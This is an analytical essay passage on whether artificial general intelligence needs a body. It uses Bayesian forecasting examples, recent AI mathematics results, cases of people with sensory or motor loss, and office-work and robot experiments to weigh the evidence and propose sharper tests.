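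The thesis that AGI needs a body by definition doesn't rule out anything about minds, so no experiment can refute it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Someone who insists on the coffee test would want to see how the model performs in a kitchen before agreeing.

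| Thesis | What it rules out | What would make it more credible |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A system that does all remote work without bodily training | Bodiless systems stop improving at some remote jobs, and bodily data gets them improving again |
| Weak | A system that does all remote work after training only on passive data | Models trained only to predict stop improving, and practice in a digital world helps |
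| Definitional | Nothing about minds | Nothing, because it is a choice of definition |

A system that practised only on computers and then did all remote work would refute the strong thesis and leave the weak one standing.

### How far one result should move a forecast

Most results could occur whether the thesis is true or false, but are more likely in one case than the other. By Bayes' rule, observing a result multiplies the odds that the thesis is true by how many times more likely that result is if the thesis is true than if it is false.

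Suppose a forecaster gives the strong thesis a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7. If she then sees a result that is four times as likely if the thesis is false as if it is true, her odds fall to 3 to 28, or about 10%. A second result of the same strength would take her below 3%, but only if it were independent of the first. Closely related models produced the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, so she should treat them as closer to one observation than to 377.

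Someone who gives the thesis that AGI needs a body a 30% chance shouldn't drop to zero even if she sees a result that is inconsistent with it. Suppose a system does all remote work and its developers say it had no bodily training. If the thesis is true, they must have overlooked some bodily data that mattered, and she might give that a 5% chance. If bodies don't matter, she might give such a system a 60% chance of existing by that time. With those numbers, her credence in the thesis falls from 30% to a little over 3%.

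The strong thesis could lose most of its support in a day if a bodiless system proved able to do all remote work. The absence of such a system is usually weaker evidence, so the thesis can gain support only slowly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone gives the thesis a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, no such system can exist today, but she thinks there was an 80% chance of seeing none even if it is false. Seeing none should then raise her credence only to about 35%. Suppose she also thinks that, if the thesis is false, there is only a 20% chance of still seeing none in 2040. Seeing none by then should raise her credence from 30% to 68%.

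### Mathematics without a body

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files himself and ran the proof through a second, independently written checker, with no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

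Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one in November. Around the same time, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

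These results count against the view that abstract reasoning fails without a body. George Lakoff, whose work on bodily metaphors Bakshi cites, argued in a 2000 book with the psychologist Rafael Núñez that people build mathematics out of physical experience, for example by thinking of a set as a container. The book is about human mathematics and doesn't forecast what machines will do, but the proofs challenge any inference from it that a mind without such experience couldn't do original mathematics.

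Tan and Jaiswal's argument loses much less support, because they regard abstraction as the part of intelligence that is easy for AI. A forecaster can account for this difference by splitting her 30% between the two versions of the strong thesis. The 30% is also an invented number.

| Possibility | Credence before | Chance of these results if true | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body is needed even for abstract reasoning | 10% | 5% | 1% |
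| A body is needed, but not for abstract reasoning | 20% | 50% | 22% |
| No body is needed | 70% | 50% | 77% |

Her total for the strong thesis falls from 30% to 23%, and the first version accounts for the whole loss.

A supporter of that version could reply that Claude took its concepts from mathematicians who had bodies. If so, people can pass on the benefits of bodily experience in writing, and an AI that can learn them by reading doesn't have to wait for robots.

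The amount of human help also matters. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), citing Quanta Magazine, reports that Alpöge guided Claude with expert knowledge over months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's 377 results needed only a single prompt. The 377 results are therefore better evidence of what a bodiless system can do by itself, although the Riemann hypothesis is the more famous problem.

None of this is evidence against the weak thesis. A model that writes proofs in Lean can act in a small, consistent world and get the results, because the checker accepts or rejects each proof.

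### People with severe sensory or motor loss

Some people grow up with much less bodily experience than others. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about age one and became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, usually never walk unaided, but their intelligence is generally normal. People born without arms and legs have earned degrees and had careers. These cases count heavily against any version of the strong thesis that requires sight, walking or skilled hands.

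People with disabilities are weaker evidence against a version of the claim that requires only some kind of body, because they can still sense the world or act on it. Nicholas Saunderson, who was blind, did arithmetic on a board of pins that he read with his fingers. A child who can't walk can still look around, and can ask someone to bring her a toy and see what happens when she drops it. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and learned language by touch. By her own account, she understood that things have names when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. We know of nobody who grew up without any sensation or movement, and we couldn't ask such a person what they had learned.

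People born both deaf and blind often have great difficulty learning language, but it is hard to tell whether the missing senses are the cause. Many of the conditions that cause deafblindness also affect the brain, and deafblind children miss most of the talk that other children overhear.

People also inherit brains that evolution shaped to control bodies. Some people born without a limb feel a phantom one, which suggests that the brain starts with a rough map of the body, including limbs that never grew. A machine doesn't inherit such a map, so it might need more experience than a disabled child does, unless it can learn something similar from text and film.

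These cases may help most in estimating the date of AGI by suggesting how much bodily experience general intelligence requires. A 20-year-old has had at most 20 years of bodily experience, even counting sleep, which is less than the 22 robot-years that Ambi's parcel sorters recorded in four years. Today's neural networks learn far less from each hour than people do, and a childhood is much more varied than sorting parcels. But if a person can become generally intelligent with a small part of the usual bodily experience, a machine that learned as efficiently might not need a huge fleet of robots.

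### Why failures at office work fit several explanations

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's jobs by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task. The highest scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, of the newer models tested in November, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

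The strong thesis predicts that systems without bodies will fall short somewhere in remote work. They did, but it isn't clear that lacking a body was the cause. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on how much other models could write that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about those models' abilities. A supporter of the strong thesis could argue that years of handling objects would cure this kind of mistake about cause and effect, but people with that experience also mistake equipment faults for discoveries. Fable 5.1 designed a chart cluttered with far too much information, which might reflect either a poor sense of space or poor taste.

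At least four explanations predict that models would fail Epoch's test. They differ about where the failures should be worst and what should cure them:

| Possible cause | Where failures should be worst | What should cure them |
|---|---|---|
| No bodily experience | Jobs that depend on space, movement or physical causes | Robot data, or something that does the same work |
| Training on tasks that are easy to grade | Open-ended jobs with no single right answer | Better ways of scoring judgement |
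| Little learning on the job | Jobs that take weeks to get to know | Better memory, or training that continues during use |
| Models that aren't good enough yet | Long and difficult jobs of every kind | More and better training of the present sort |

Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples. This best fits the second explanation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported on a test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. It found little evidence that they learned from their mistakes, which supports the third explanation. Progress on the video game Slay the Spire supports the fourth. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning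 more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty.

Epoch's result should therefore barely change anyone's confidence in the strong thesis. Epoch's choice of tasks also makes complete failure more likely. It removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing it however much they improve.

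### Three sharper tests

A laboratory could test the strong thesis more directly by training two models with the same amount of computing. One would get robot recordings and the other an equal amount of extra text and film. It would then compare the models on work such as contracts, accounts and programming. If the first model did better, the robot data would have improved its abilities beyond robotics. The laboratory should also train a third model on the same recordings with the actions shuffled, so that the movements no longer match what the camera shows. If that model gained just as much, the benefit would have come from the extra video and not from the link between acting and seeing.

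If the models answer about 60% of questions correctly, the test would need roughly 9,400 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, and about 1,500 to detect a five-point one. Giving both models the same questions would reduce those numbers. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so the laboratory would need to train each model several times.

The nearest study, *Play to Generalize* (2025), trained a model with 7 billion parameters to play simple arcade games such as Snake by trial and error. The model got better at mathematics problems that involve pictures, although the games contained no equations or worked solutions. This is modest evidence for the weak thesis, since the model learned by acting but had no body. Robot researchers have mostly checked whether learning to act harms a model's other abilities, as in the 2025 experiments where it made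 a model forget how to describe a scene. Preventing that loss is useful, but it doesn't show that robot data improves reasoning.

Another test would check whether the remaining failures cluster on spatial and causal tasks. Before any model attempts the tasks, people would rate how much each one depends on space, movement or physical causes, and also how long and how open-ended it is. Length and open-endedness need to be rated because they could explain the failures instead. Suppose models fail 20% of clearly defined tasks and 60% of open-ended ones, whether or not the tasks are spatial. If most of the open-ended tasks happen to be spatial, most failures will be spatial too, and the strong thesis will wrongly appear to be supported.

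The Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, may already be a good set of tasks for this. A reader of the summary by Hong and colleagues compared their results with it. By the reader's figures, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. These scores come from older models, and the failure categories describe the quality of the work, not the kind of skill it needed. Rating the projects for spatial content and rerunning them with current models would be an inexpensive first attempt.

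Such a test should also vary the wording and layout of its questions, because a model could pass familiar puzzles about falling bottles and still fail when the shelf is arranged differently. Bakshi describes a similar problem with tests of whether models understand other people's beliefs. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on most of one set of standard tasks, but another study found that models did much worse when researchers reworded the questions to provoke mistakes.

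The evidence most relevant to dates would be whether progress on remote work stalls until a system gets bodily data. Epoch has begun to record this progress. In February, its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed all his tasks. Between the October and November tests, the score of Anthropic's best model rose by 17 points, while the score of OpenAI's best model did not change. A few months is too short a period to identify a stall, and the rounds of testing are only roughly comparable. Anyone looking for a stall should define it beforehand, for example as two years without improvement on spatial tasks while scores on other tasks keep rising.

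Even if progress clearly stalled and then resumed when a company added robot data, the data might not be the reason, because a new model usually differs from the last in many ways. Outsiders also seldom know everything that went into training. Spinelli and Martins describe GPT-5.1 as having had no experience of bodies or simulated worlds, but they had to rely on what OpenAI had published. The controlled comparison of two models would help because it changes only one thing.

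### Moving definitions and slow robots

Evidence can't settle much if people redefine intelligence whenever a machine passes a test. If a bodiless system did all remote work, a supporter of the claim could use the distinction in *NeuroAI and Beyond* to call its intelligence "simulated" and still maintain that AGI needs a body. Someone could also say that Claude doesn't understand the Riemann proof, though people don't understand it yet either. The readable guide that Rubinstein is writing, with help from several AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 statements that it didn't prove.

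The remedy is to name the test in advance. Bakshi does this with five predictions about general intelligence, each tied to a family of benchmarks and to a result that would count against it. Ma and Narayanan choose their four properties before they consider any machine, and warn against treating human traits such as emotion and consciousness as part of intelligence. *NeuroAI and Beyond* also claims that small changes to a task can disrupt a current model's performance where they wouldn't disrupt a person's, which is easier to test than the paper's distinction between simulated and actual intelligence.

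There is sometimes a good reason to change a test. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. If a model passes and then can't do the job, the test was a poor one. It is more suspicious when a critic drops a test without finding such a failure. People who think bodies don't matter can also change the definition of AGI, by narrowing it to what models already do. Mollick acknowledges this risk and says that his definition leaves out most actual jobs.

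Slow progress in robotics should hardly change a forecaster's confidence in the strong thesis, because poor hands and scarce data would hold robots back whether or not intelligence needs a body.

Robot experiments provide better evidence when they keep the same body and change only the controller. Spinelli and Martins noticed that a person steering their robot would normally turn to face the toy penguin and then drive straight at it. GPT-5.1 tended to drive forward while the penguin was still off to one side, then correct slightly and repeat, so it approached in a spiral. They didn't test a model with robot training, so we don't know whether bodily experience would have straightened the path. A better experiment would include such a model, as well as a person limited to the same still images and commands.

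Comparing bodiless models with people and robot-trained models on the same controls could also explain why no model got an item into the washing machine in the simulated humanoid test. If people failed too, the problem would be the humanoid's hands or the controls. If people and robot-trained models succeeded while bodiless models kept failing, supporters of the strong thesis would have a clear example of something bodily training teaches, though they would still have to show that bodiless models have the same weakness in remote work.
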